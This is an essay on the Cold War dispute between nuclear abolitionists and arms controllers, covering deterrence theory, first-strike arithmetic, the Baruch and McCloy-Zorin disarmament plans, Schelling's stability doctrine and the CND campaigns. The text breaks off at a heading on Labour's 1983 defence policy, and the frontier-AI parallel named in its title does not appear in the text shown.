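# Abolition versus arms control: the dispute over the goal of the anti-nuclear movement, and its counterpart over frontier AI

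## What abolitionists and arms controllers each wanted

Nuclear abolition means eliminating all nuclear weapons. Nuclear arms control means restraint or cooperation between adversaries over these weapons to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. It need not reduce the number of weapons. Since about 1960, people who feared nuclear war have disagreed about which to ask for. Abolitionists judge every policy by whether it brings elimination closer, and many object that arms control made the arsenals respectable. Arms controllers want to make the existing standoff safer, and have mostly thought elimination either unreachable or dangerous to attempt.

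### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence is the prevention of an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. President Kennedy gave the official American version in his 1961 budget message, which an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes. Enough forces had to survive a first strike, the attack that opens a nuclear war, and then get through the enemy's defences to inflict "unacceptable losses". The victim's retaliation is called a second strike, and a second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive a surprise attack and then be used to retaliate.

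Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, stressed this distinction, arguing that owning bombs was not enough to deter an attack. A journalist had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union armed with ten thousand missiles. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that even if the ten bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate sites, the chance of one surviving so large an attack was about one in a million. Any survivor would still need an order to retaliate, enough fuel to reach its target and a way past the air defences.

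Counterforce is the use of nuclear weapons against the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. It worries strategists, even though it sounds more humane than attacking cities, because it can reward the side that fires first. Suppose two states each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, each missile carries three warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy a silo. The state that fires first can use 67 missiles to destroy all 100 of its enemy's and still have 33 left. Both governments know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire early even if neither wants a war. If each missile carried only one warhead, an attacker that fired all 100 would destroy 50 silos and have no missiles left, while its victim would still have 50.

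Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a crisis or by building more weapons. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that people who reason this way call both fast, accurate missiles and effective missile defences "destabilising", because they threaten the other side's ability to retaliate. They call missile submarines stabilising, because an attacker cannot easily find them. An arms controller can thus welcome a new submarine and oppose a missile defence system. Stability does not last by itself. The political scientists Lieber and Press argue that "stalemate" fairly described the later Cold War, but that improved accuracy has since made disarming strikes feasible again.

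### Disarmament plans before 1960

According to the historian Richard Dean Burns in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, diplomats from the Hague Conference of 1899 onwards used "disarmament" for every effort to limit, reduce or control weapons, and few of them meant total elimination. After 1945, several prominent proposals did call for total elimination, at least of nuclear weapons.

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, how the world might control atomic energy. One of them was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Their paper, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. In it they considered the obvious idea, outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check,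 and unanimously rejected it. Most of the work of producing atomic power is also the work of producing a bomb, so a state that is allowed to produce power can quickly turn to making bombs, and its suspicion of its neighbours gives it a motive to cheat. They cited an estimate that a single uranium-enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, and remarked that nobody can search intelligently for a factory without knowing the principle it works on. They proposed an international authority that would itself run all the dangerous activities, starting with the raw materials.

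Bernard Baruch took the scheme to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and added penalties. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked that no great power be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Baruch also warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might produce a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Later writers use "breakout" to mean the sudden or secret production of forbidden weapons under a disarmament agreement.

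Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans meant to keep their arsenal while others renounced theirs. Burns thinks they "were not far off target", and quotes Baruch's remark in December 1946 that America could get what it wanted because it had the bomb and the others did not. But the documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Burns prefers the judgment of another historian, Barton Bernstein, that neither government would take the risks the other required.

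By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories warned in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They wanted governments to renounce war itself, a broader goal than abolition as later campaigners understood it, and welcomed an agreement to give up nuclear weapons "only as a first step". They argued that once a war began, both sides would start building the bombs again, since a side that did not would lose. When a state rebuilds an arsenal it had given up, this is now called reconstitution, and the risk of it remains one of the main arguments against abolition without deeper political change.

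The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, made the most sweeping offer. In his address to the UN General Assembly on 18 September 1959, he proposed general and complete disarmament (GCD). Within four years, all states would dissolve their armies, navies, air forces and general staffs, destroy their nuclear weapons and keep only police with light firearms, all under an international control body. According to the UN record of the committee debate, the first stage would limit the Soviet Union, the United States and China to 1.7 million troops each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. Khrushchev argued against stopping at partial disarmament because it would leave states able to attack, and each government would fear losing the weapons in which it was strongest. He still wanted a ban on nuclear tests without delay, and listed smaller steps he would accept if the West refused GCD, including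 a nuclear-free zone in central Europe.

The American magazine Time criticized the proposals as "fantastic". Kennedy answered with his own disarmament plan in 1961. Burns regards both plans as appeals to opinion, since neither leader had reason to expect acceptance. The negotiations that followed stalled over verification. Washington wanted inspectors to check the forces each side kept as well as those it destroyed, and Moscow called this espionage.

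The 1946 dispute was also about whether control or disarmament should come first. The United States wanted control in place before it gave anything up, and the Soviet Union would not accept what Khrushchev called "control without disarmament". Either order left one side feeling exposed in the meantime. According to Burns, academic specialists began in the early 1950s to replace the word "disarmament", which had utopian associations, with "arms control". Around 1960, Thomas Schelling, Morton Halperin and others turned the new term into a doctrine.

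### What each side counts as success

If two rival powers each kept 500 warheads on submarines for a century and never used them, an arms controller would consider this a success, or close to it. An abolitionist would see a century in which two governments threatened to kill tens of millions of people and may have avoided nuclear war largely by luck. Abolitionists most fear that nuclear weapons will become permanent, because they expect weapons kept forever to go off eventually. Arms controllers fear a crisis in which a government launches its missiles because it expects to lose them otherwise. Many of them also fear the last stage of disarmament, when a state that had hidden a few bombs could dictate to everyone else.

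The two camps can nevertheless support many of the same measures. A test ban appeals to abolitionists as a way to limit new weapons, and to arms controllers as a way to slow the arms race and the spread of the bomb. The wider public, worried about radioactive fallout, also came to favour a ban. Burns reports that support in American Gallup polls rose from 20 per cent to 63 per cent in the three years to 1957. Both camps can support deep cuts until the remaining forces are small enough for an enemy to destroy in one strike. At that point an arms controller wants to stop, or at least to change the kind of weapon before going lower, while an abolitionist wants to continue to zero.

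### The legitimation objection

Richard Falk, an emeritus professor of international law at Princeton, thinks this overlap has misled people. Falk (2016), in *Why Arms Control Is the Enemy of Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that arms controllers want to stabilise a nuclear-armed world and disarmers want to end it, and that one cannot serve both purposes by default. His case is the best-developed version of the legitimation objection, the charge that regulating a dangerous thing makes it acceptable and so helps it to last. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

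1. The states that own nuclear weapons will give them up only under strong pressure from their publics and from other governments.
2. That pressure depends on people seeing the weapons as an intolerable danger and their possession as wrong.
3. Arms control makes accidents and needless crises rarer, and it treats possession by the present owners as normal.
4. Arms control does not itself lead to zero. Governments that call disarmament their "ultimate" goal have in practice removed it from policy.
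5. Arms control therefore weakens the pressure for abolition, unless governments tie it to an actual plan for disarmament.

Falk argues for the later steps and mostly takes the first two for granted. In *Deconstructing the Struggle Against Nuclearism* (2022), he argues that giving up certain weapons makes disarmament "seem less necessary rather than more attainable". He sees the same pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Article VI obliges the parties to pursue disarmament negotiations, but he argues that policing the treaty has kept the number of nuclear-armed states small and so reduced their incentive to disarm.

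The condition in the fifth step matters because Falk does not reject every limited measure. He has long favoured a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, known as no first use, and Falk (2020) declines to choose between refusing all arms control and giving up on disarmament. Others have tried to meet his condition. The essay *U.S. Arms Control Policy in a Time Warp* (2001) urged the United States to stop organising arms control around deterrence and to seek verified agreements aimed at eliminating nuclear weapons.

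The claim that arms control was itself an obstacle to abolition is doubtful. Falk recalls hoping that the end of the Cold War would bring an irresistible demand for disarmament, but there was, in his words, "no push from below, and no interest from above". That fits the claim, but Falk attributes much of this to the nuclear bureaucracy, and elsewhere he adds the weapons laboratories, the arms industry and the leverage that governments think the bomb gives them. All of these would have hindered abolition even without arms control treaties. Showing that arms control was an obstacle would require cases in which an agreement weakened pressure for abolition that was otherwise making progress. Falk also concedes that small successes may keep up campaigners' morale, which would help sustain that pressure.

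### The arms controllers' reply

Arms controllers answer that unmanaged arsenals can kill everyone before abolition arrives. Beneath his own essay, Falk reprints an example of this reasoning from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group. The June 2016 editorial noted that American strategy required forces able to destroy nearly 1,000 targets and to launch within minutes. This pushed Russia to keep many of its missiles ready to fire on warning of an attack, which raised the danger of a war by miscalculation. The editorial argued that a no-first-use pledge would reduce that danger now, whatever happened to disarmament later.

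Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that unmanaged arsenals carry a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year and that abolition takes 50 years. The chance of reaching abolition without a war is then 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. If arms control cuts the yearly risk to 0.2 per cent, the chance over the same period rises to about 90 per cent. But if arms control also postpones abolition, as Falk argues, the gain disappears once the wait reaches about 250 years. If abolition never comes, any constant yearly risk makes war almost certain eventually.

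On these figures, an abolitionist who rejects arms control on safety grounds has to believe that it makes abolition take about five times as long, or that it barely lowers the risk. An abolitionist could still reject it on moral grounds. The calculation also assumes that the danger ends once the last warhead is gone, which the 1955 manifesto denied.

The camps also compare arms control with different alternatives. A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sets out three options: competition between disarmed states, nuclear competition without stabilising measures, and nuclear competition with them. Arms controllers usually defend stabilised nuclear competition as better than the unstabilised form, while abolitionists compare it with a disarmed world and find it worse.

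### Governments had a purpose of their own

Governments negotiate treaties, not abolitionists or arms controllers, and Maurer's account helps explain why the results so often disappointed both camps. He distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different theory of what causes war. People who blame arms industries, military bureaucracies and the attitudes they foster want disarmament. Those who blame certain kinds of weapons want stability. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning agreements that hold a dangerous rival back and leave the more peaceful powers ahead. Maurer defends the logic of seeking advantage, since a clear lead for states content with the existing order might deter an attack, but this approach offers little to anyone who wants fewer weapons or a steadier balance.

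His main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against missiles. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency, wanted to stop such defences because they thought them destabilising. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, disagreed. They expected American electronics to produce a far better system than the Soviet one, and wanted to build it at 12 sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase, which passed only on the vice president's vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for the rest, and began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low level.

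The treaty allowed each side two defensive bases, later reduced to one. It also permitted research on new technologies and some testing, and it included a right of withdrawal, which the Pentagon and White House staff had insisted on with future deployment in mind. Advocates of stability could see the treaty as a permanent settlement, while Laird's side could see it as a pause. In the 1980s disarmers also embraced the treaty, because they thought deep cuts were easier when neither side had a shield. The United States announced its withdrawal in 2001.

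The treaty's history complicates Falk's objection. An agreement may fail to lead to disarmament because of the arms controllers' doctrine, or equally because officials only ever intended to compete on better terms.

Four questions therefore apply to each dispute since 1960: what the campaigners asked for, which of their opponents wanted more and which wanted less, what the campaigners obtained, and whether the outcome moved the world toward abolition or away from it. Counting warheads will not settle the last question, because a treaty can halve two arsenals and leave both governments more comfortable with keeping the rest.

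## How arms control was devised around 1960 as an alternative to disarmament

In November 1958, five NATO governments and five from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, sent experts to Geneva to work out how to prevent a surprise attack. According to a Soviet note circulated at the United Nations, they met for more than five weeks, until 18 December, and never agreed on an agenda. Moscow's position, according to a Soviet broadcast in the CIA's files, was that measures against surprise attack were useless unless governments took steps toward disarmament at the same time. On the last day, the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported, the chief Soviet delegate complained that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to collect military information.

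The complaint had some substance. According to a record published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, William Foster, who led the American delegation, described Soviet secrecy as a valuable military asset and said that hiding a missile base was equivalent to hardening it against attack. An inspector who counted the missiles would also learn where they were.

Thomas Schelling, an economist then at RAND, wrote a paper on the subject while the conference was still in session. It became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He pointed out that governments treated the prevention of surprise attack as a kind of disarmament, although its immediate purpose was to protect weapons. A surprise attacker would mainly target the victim's retaliatory forces, so any scheme to prevent the attack has to keep those forces safe. Schelling doubted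 that it made sense to protect America's nuclear bombers as a first step toward scrapping them. He suggested that governments might do better to accept mutual deterrence as the best source of stability they were likely to find.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1960

On 20 and 21 May 1960, a group of American scientists, lawyers and strategists met in a closed conference at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences to discuss draft papers for a special issue of its journal, Daedalus. The issue, *Arms Control* (1960), appeared that autumn. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, wrote that nobody could have assembled such a collection a year earlier. He had sought American points of view, partly because any treaty would have to satisfy the US Senate. Donald Brennan, a mathematician at MIT, edited the issue and the book that grew out of it, the Academy's *Arms Control, Disarmament and National Security*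 (1961).

Brennan defined arms control to cover the development, deployment and use of forces as well as their size. It could even rest on tacit cooperation, as when the warring powers refrained from using gas in the Second World War. He judged any measure by whether it removed more danger than it introduced. He warned that arms control would probably cost more than existing policy, because inspection was expensive.

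A summer study followed in the same city. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012), the participants included the physicist Hans Bethe, the lawyer Louis Sohn, Schelling, and Morton Halperin, a young political scientist Schelling had brought to Harvard. Halperin pressed Schelling for a short primer on arms control, and together they wrote *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), notes that they named no final goal beyond making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. They wrote that the aims of arms control and of national military strategy "should be substantially the same".

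The historian David Atkinson writes in Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* that a Harvard-MIT seminar discussed the book's chapters as the two men wrote them. The seminar's members included McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser. Schelling recalled that officials in the new administration had the book within two weeks of the inauguration.

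In London, Hedley Bull, a young Australian scholar, reached similar conclusions by another route. He had helped research *The Arms Race* (1958), a long case for comprehensive disarmament by Philip Noel-Baker, the British politician who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1959. Bull's book, *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961), rejected much of that case. Bull doubted that armaments were the main cause of war. He also argued that no treaty could abolish the capacity for organised violence, because disarmed states would still have the people, knowledge and industry to rearm.

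### Fear of being struck first

Schelling set out the new doctrine in his contribution to the 1960 issue, which the journal later reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005). He began by claiming that military technology had itself become a main cause of the danger. Bombers on open airfields and missiles in vulnerable silos gave each government a reason to attack first. In the earlier paper he had compared this to a Western gunfight, in which each man shoots because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first.

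For states, that assurance comes from second-strike forces. Schelling therefore approved of some weapons that disarmers found especially repellent. A well-hidden missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit another missile gives its owner no reason to fire first. He compared two such forces to the hostages that rulers who hated each other once exchanged to make sure they kept their bargains. The arrangement needed no trust, and Schelling thought agreement might even be easier if both governments openly admitted their distrust.

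A good agreement may therefore provide for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones. Schelling noted that people most often defended limited measures as steps toward ultimate disarmament. He wanted instead to judge each measure by whether it made the military balance more stable.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in silos. Each missile carries one warhead, which has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one state fires all 100 missiles, one at each of the other's silos, it destroys about 80 of them. The victim has about 20 missiles left and the attacker has none.

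The attacker uses more missiles than it destroys, but a government that already expects war will compare striking first with being struck. If it waits, it may lose 80 missiles and have only 20 left to reply with. Striking first means it faces retaliation from 20 missiles instead of an attack by 100.

If each state moves 50 of its missiles to submarines that nobody can find, an attacker can aim only at the 50 remaining silos. If it fires one missile at each silo, it destroys 40, and the victim keeps 10 missiles on land and 50 at sea. If it uses its whole force and fires two at each silo, each silo has a 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, chance of surviving, so about 2 silos remain and the victim still has about 52 missiles.

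Neither state has given up any weapons, yet a government that sees a doubtful radar signal can now wait, because even the worst attack leaves it with at least 50 missiles. Some temptation to strike first remains, because doing so would still reduce the retaliation from 100 missiles to 52. The table compares other forces on the same assumptions, with the attacker firing everything it usefully can.

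| Force on each side | Missiles fired at silos | Missiles the victim has left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in silos | 100 | 20 |
| 30 in silos | 30 | 6 |
| 50 in silos, 50 on submarines | 100 | 52 |
| 100 in silos, 50 on submarines | 150 | 62 |
| 50 on submarines only | 0 | 50 |

Disarming from 100 silo missiles to 30 would leave the victim of a first strike with only 6. Adding 50 submarine missiles to the original 100 would triple the surviving force, even though it is an arms build-up. But scrapping the silos and keeping 50 missiles at sea would halve both arsenals and leave an attacker with no missiles it could target.

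Schelling had done a similar calculation in 1958. He supposed that a state needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each incoming missile had an even chance of destroying its target. If the state had 200 missiles, the enemy would need just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If the state had 400, the enemy would need more than 800, and if it had 800, more than 2,400. A high ceiling would make cheating harder, since a violator would have to build a larger multiple of the permitted number. He cautioned that such a simple model was not a strong argument for an arms race. The result also assumes that each missile carries one warhead, which stopped being true when the superpowers introduced multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s.

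### Schelling's doubts, and restraint without treaties

Schelling acknowledged that deciding whether a weapon is stabilising takes technical analysis, so experts will disagree and the public will struggle to follow them. The analysis also dates quickly. A satellite that seems to offer reassuring warning may look a year later like an aid to the attacker's targeting. Negotiators might outlaw accurate guidance and then discover that mobile missiles, which they wanted to encourage, depended on it. He thought small measures were also likely to favour one side, whereas the biases in a large package tend to cancel out.

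Schelling saw the same troubles in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Between two of the conferences, someone worked out that a state might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which made a ban look harder to police. He thought negotiators should expect such discoveries in every case.

This was one reason for his interest in restraint without treaties. Since late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had refrained from testing nuclear weapons, with no formal agreement or inspection. Schelling believed that each superpower held back partly because it expected the other to resume if it did not. He also pointed out that patrolling bombers kept to certain lines and that neither side jammed the other's military communications. Limits of this kind have to be simple, because nobody writes them down. A rule against all tests, or against any use of nuclear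 weapons in a limited war, is easier to recognise than a ceiling on explosive power.

The two governments also had to understand each other's purposes. If Washington built more missile submarines to make surprise attack less attractive, Moscow might see only more missiles. Schelling therefore thought American officials should explain their defence budget at home in terms of deterrence and hope the Russians would listen.

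Events gave him mixed support. The unwritten moratorium on testing ended after less than three years, when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. But the unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons in war has held since 1945.

### The rival programme: general and complete disarmament

As the Cambridge professors took up their posts in Washington, the government they had joined was discussing the abolition of national armies. John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, held three rounds of talks between June and September 1961. The principles they agreed on appear in the United Nations' *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), which the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *McCloy-Zorin Accords* reproduces. The statement made "general and complete"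 disarmament the goal of negotiations. States would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. They would disarm in agreed stages under strict international control, with the reductions balanced so that nobody gained a military advantage at any stage.

The talks took place during a crisis over Berlin. On 27 July, midway through the Moscow round, Khrushchev told McCloy that a speech by Kennedy amounted to an ultimatum, according to a record of their conversation, *Problems of Disarmament*. The negotiators had to leave out a sentence on inspecting the forces each side kept, which mattered a great deal to the Americans. McCloy set it out in a separate letter on 20 September, and Zorin replied the same day. The notes to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* record that Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Bundy the result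 was "not a disarmament agreement or plan".

The Soviet Union presented a draft treaty on 15 March 1962 at a new eighteen-nation conference in Geneva, which France refused to attend. The United States presented an outline of a treaty on 18 April. Both plans had three stages and ended in general and complete disarmament.

The dispute over inspecting retained forces continued. Inspectors who watch a state destroy 30 missiles do not learn how many it has left. But, as Foster had seen in 1958, inspectors who find the remaining missiles also supply the information needed to attack them. The Soviet Union had far fewer intercontinental missiles than the United States and relied on secrecy to protect them. The American outline offered a compromise in which each country would be divided into zones and open more of them to inspection as disarmament advanced, but Moscow rejected it.

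The order of reductions was just as hard to settle. Moscow wanted to destroy all missiles, bombers and other nuclear delivery vehicles and close foreign bases in the first stage. That would have removed the American deterrent in Europe while leaving the Soviet Union with large armies nearby. Washington proposed to cut major weapons by 30 per cent in the first stage and by half of what remained in the second. Equal percentage cuts would have preserved the American lead until late in the process, and they would not have made the balance more stable. In the earlier example, 100 silo missiles would fall to 70 and then to 35, and the number surviving an attack would fall from 20 to 14 and then to 7.

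In September 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to let the two superpowers keep a limited number of missiles until the end of the second stage. He was conceding the arms controllers' point that a state cannot safely give up its deterrent while others may still have hidden weapons. But the two governments never agreed on how many missiles to allow or how to make sure there were no others.

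Burns saw the two governments' plans as appeals to opinion, and Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, believes that each government arranged the stages of its plan so that the other would object. Gromyko's offer is perhaps the best evidence of serious intent, since it addressed a real American worry, though it committed Moscow to very little while inspection remained unsettled. Schelling had already written in 1960 that if Washington had to keep proposing complete disarmament while it worked for stable deterrence, "our insincerity should be as manifest as the inconsistency", because otherwise the Russians might not know which policy to believe.

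### What the disarmers objected

Noel-Baker thought the main purpose of arms control should be to end all war. Brennan replied in Daedalus that this goal was desirable but would require either a change in national outlook that nobody knew how to bring about or international machinery that could settle every serious quarrel, including those between Israel and the Arab states and between France and the Algerian nationalists. That would take a long time at best, he wrote, and avoiding a nuclear war in the meantime would be worth a great deal even if those quarrels continued.

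Schelling admitted that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful, disarmed world. But he suspected disarmers of a double standard. They held that people could not live with weapons without using them, yet assumed that the same people could disarm completely and never start another arms race. He added that a country would gain more by cheating in a world with few weapons, where a small secret advantage could be decisive. He returned to this argument in a 2009 essay. He showed that disarmament has dangers of its own, but not that they are greater than those of deterrence, and he gave no estimate of either.

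The journal also printed an argument for unilateral disarmament by the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who supported the policy and wrote at the request of Holton and his colleagues. Fromm agreed that mutual fear was the most likely cause of nuclear war, and quoted the RAND strategist Herman Kahn in support. But he drew the opposite conclusion from Schelling, arguing that if one superpower disarmed, the other would lose its main reason to attack. Brennan thought such a policy might secure physical survival, but was unlikely to preserve a country's political independence or standard of living.

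Since neither superpower was about to disarm alone, Fromm recommended a more limited plan by the psychologist Charles Osgood. A government would announce a step, such as closing a base, that clearly reduced the threat to its enemy without crippling its own defences, and would invite the enemy to respond. If the enemy did, bigger steps could follow. Brennan was willing to call this arms control, and it closely resembles Schelling's restraint without treaties. But Fromm hoped the steps would continue until both sides had disarmed completely, while Schelling wanted each side to keep a secure retaliatory force.

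Fromm also argued that deterrence would do harm even if it never failed, because people who live for years under the threat of destruction, and who plan the destruction of others, become callous and lose the values they are supposed to be defending. He offered this as a psychological judgment, with little evidence. The arms controllers hardly answered him. Brennan's essay distinguished physical survival, political survival and the survival of a standard of living. Henry Kissinger, another contributor, had suggested adding "moral survival", which Brennan agreed was very important but left out because it would complicate his discussion.

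Not all the contributors shared Schelling's indifference to the final goal. Jerome Wiesner, who chaired the editorial board and soon became Kennedy's science adviser, wanted to halt the arms race and thought a lasting peace was achievable within a lifetime. Brennan found comprehensive programmes more attractive, but turned to limited ones mainly because they might be easier to negotiate. The political scientist William Fox ruled out a single leap to complete disarmament but hoped that modest controls would create the confidence for deeper ones, which was the step-by-step reasoning Schelling wanted to avoid.

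In 1963 the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz made a harsher attack, calling Schelling and others like him "new civilian militarists". Epicenter reports that Schelling told Atkinson many years later that he did not mind being called a Cold Warrior. He said he had wanted deterrence to work in both directions so that there would be no war, and had never felt he should apologise for it.

That defence leaves out part of his advice. In July 1961, Kennedy read a paper by Schelling on how to use nuclear weapons if fighting broke out over Berlin. According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling advised Kennedy to choose targets for the message they would send to Moscow, and to plan for "a war of nerve". The essay describes this advice as hard to reconcile with *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated the risk of nuclear war as something both sides should reduce.

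Schelling himself had pointed out a connection between the two. Once both sides had secure forces, a small nuclear strike would be less likely to provoke an all-out reply, so a threat to carry one out might become more believable. This was an advantage for a government that had promised to defend West Berlin against much larger armies. A disarmer could fairly answer that the new stability had made nuclear threats easier to use. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official who did not favor disarmament, doubted that such strikes would stay small. He said that if the Americans used three weapons, the Russians might use six and the Americans would then use twelve, until somebody decided it was better to strike first with everything.

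## British unilateralism from CND to Labour's 1983 defeat

Unilateralism is the demand that one's own country give up nuclear weapons without waiting for others. Fromm defended unilateral disarmament in an academic journal but did not expect either superpower to try it. In Britain, a mass movement took up the idea, and Labour, one of the two parties that alternated in government, adopted it twice.

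### The case for disarming alone

Many unilateralists thought it wrong to threaten to kill millions of civilians, whatever the Soviet Union did. This argument applied to Britain's membership of NATO, the American-led alliance, as well as to its own bomb, because NATO members relied on American threats of the same kind. The more consistent campaigners therefore wanted Britain to leave NATO too, but the Labour Party never accepted this.

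Others hoped that Britain would set an example. Only three states had nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and one that gave them up might persuade other countries not to build their own. Nobody could offer much evidence that foreign governments would respond this way, and France tested its first bomb in 1960.

Campaigners also argued that nuclear bases made Britain, a small and crowded island, one of the first targets in any war. Scrapping the British force would not have solved this problem, since the American bases would still have been targets. Anyone who relied on this argument also had to demand the removal of American nuclear weapons.

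Multilateralists, who wanted Britain to disarm only as part of an agreement, replied that Britain could not bargain with weapons it had already given up. Aneurin Bevan, the hero of Labour's left, shocked his followers by siding with them at the party's 1957 conference. He said that if Britain renounced the hydrogen bomb, its foreign secretary would go "naked into the conference chamber". The World Socialist Movement's *Swords into swords*, which recalls the speech, criticises Labour from the opposite side, objecting that in the 1980s the party proposed to scrap British missile submarines while accepting that American ones would keep patrolling.

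### The first wave, 1958 to 1961

The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) grew out of a committee that met in November 1957, the year Britain first tested a hydrogen bomb. Its chairman, John Collins, a canon of St Paul's Cathedral, and its president, Bertrand Russell, launched it at a public meeting in London in February 1958. That Easter several thousand people marched from London to Aldermaston, the Berkshire village where Britain designed its warheads. A small pacifist group, the Direct Action Committee, had organised the march. CND took it over the next year, reversed the route so that it ended in London, and drew tens of thousands of people each Easter. Bulkeley, Goodwin and colleagues (1981), writing from the left in *'If at first you don't succeed ...'*, put the number of people who took part in the campaign up to 1964 in the hundreds of thousands, many of them new to politics.

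Collins wanted to convert the Labour Party and then wait for it to win an election, but Russell doubted there was time. In October 1960 Russell resigned as CND's president and helped to found the Committee of 100, which wanted the same thing from the government as CND but organised mass civil disobedience to get it. Collins feared that lawbreaking would alienate the trade unionists and voters whom CND needed. In September 1961 a court sent Russell, then 89, to prison for a week, and a few days later police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square.

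For a while Collins's strategy seemed to work. At Labour's annual conference each trade union cast a single "block vote" on behalf of all its affiliated members, so a few union leaders could decide a motion. Frank Cousins, who led the largest union, the Transport and General Workers, was a unilateralist. At Scarborough in October 1960 the conference passed his union's motion by about 43,000 votes out of 6.5 million, and a similar motion from the engineering union by a wider margin.

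Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, refused to accept the result. He told the delegates that Labour MPs had won their seats the year before on a promise to support NATO and could not honourably reverse themselves overnight. He said he would "fight and fight and fight again to save the party we love". His supporters spent the next year lobbying the unions and local parties. Several big unions changed sides, and the 1961 conference at Blackpool backed Gaitskell by more than two to one.

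CND had won over some union executives but not the country, so it could lose Labour's support as quickly as it had gained it. The movement shrank after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty ended most of the fallout that had led many people to join, which fits Falk's charge that limited agreements weaken the pressure for abolition. But CND had already lost its best chance of changing British policy two years before the treaty. When Labour returned to office in 1964, it kept the Polaris programme, under which British submarines would carry American-made missiles with British warheads.

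### The second wave

In December 1979 NATO decided to station 464 American cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II missiles in western Europe from 1983, unless talks with Moscow made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union had been deploying a new missile, the SS-20. Britain agreed to take 160 of the cruise missiles, which fly low like small pilotless aircraft. In July 1980 Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government also decided to replace Polaris with Trident, a more powerful American missile.

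CND's national membership grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to around 100,000 by the mid-1980s. In September 1981 a group of women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, the Berkshire air base that was to receive the first cruise missiles, and set up a peace camp outside it. In December 1982 about 30,000 women joined hands around the nine-mile fence. Many of the women at the camp routinely broke the law, as the Committee of 100 had done, but this time CND's leaders supported them.

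In April 1980 the historian E. P. Thompson and others launched European Nuclear Disarmament with an appeal for a continent free of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal". They asked the United States to withhold its new missiles and the Soviet Union to stop deploying the SS-20, which was Thompson's attempt to answer the old complaint that unilateralists put pressure only on their own side. Thompson thought the two alliances sustained each other, since each government used the other's weapons to justify its own. He wanted citizens on both sides to act together without waiting for diplomats, and he sought out independent groups in eastern Europe, such as the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77. Official Soviet peace organisations attacked him for it. Meanwhile, American campaigners were asking for the smaller step of a freeze by both superpowers.

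Thompson's appeal was fairer than a purely British demand, but its practical weakness was that campaigning for it was much riskier in the Soviet bloc. People in Prague could go to prison for asking about the SS-20, whereas campaigners in London could vote against a government that accepted cruise missiles.

### Labour's 1983 defence policy

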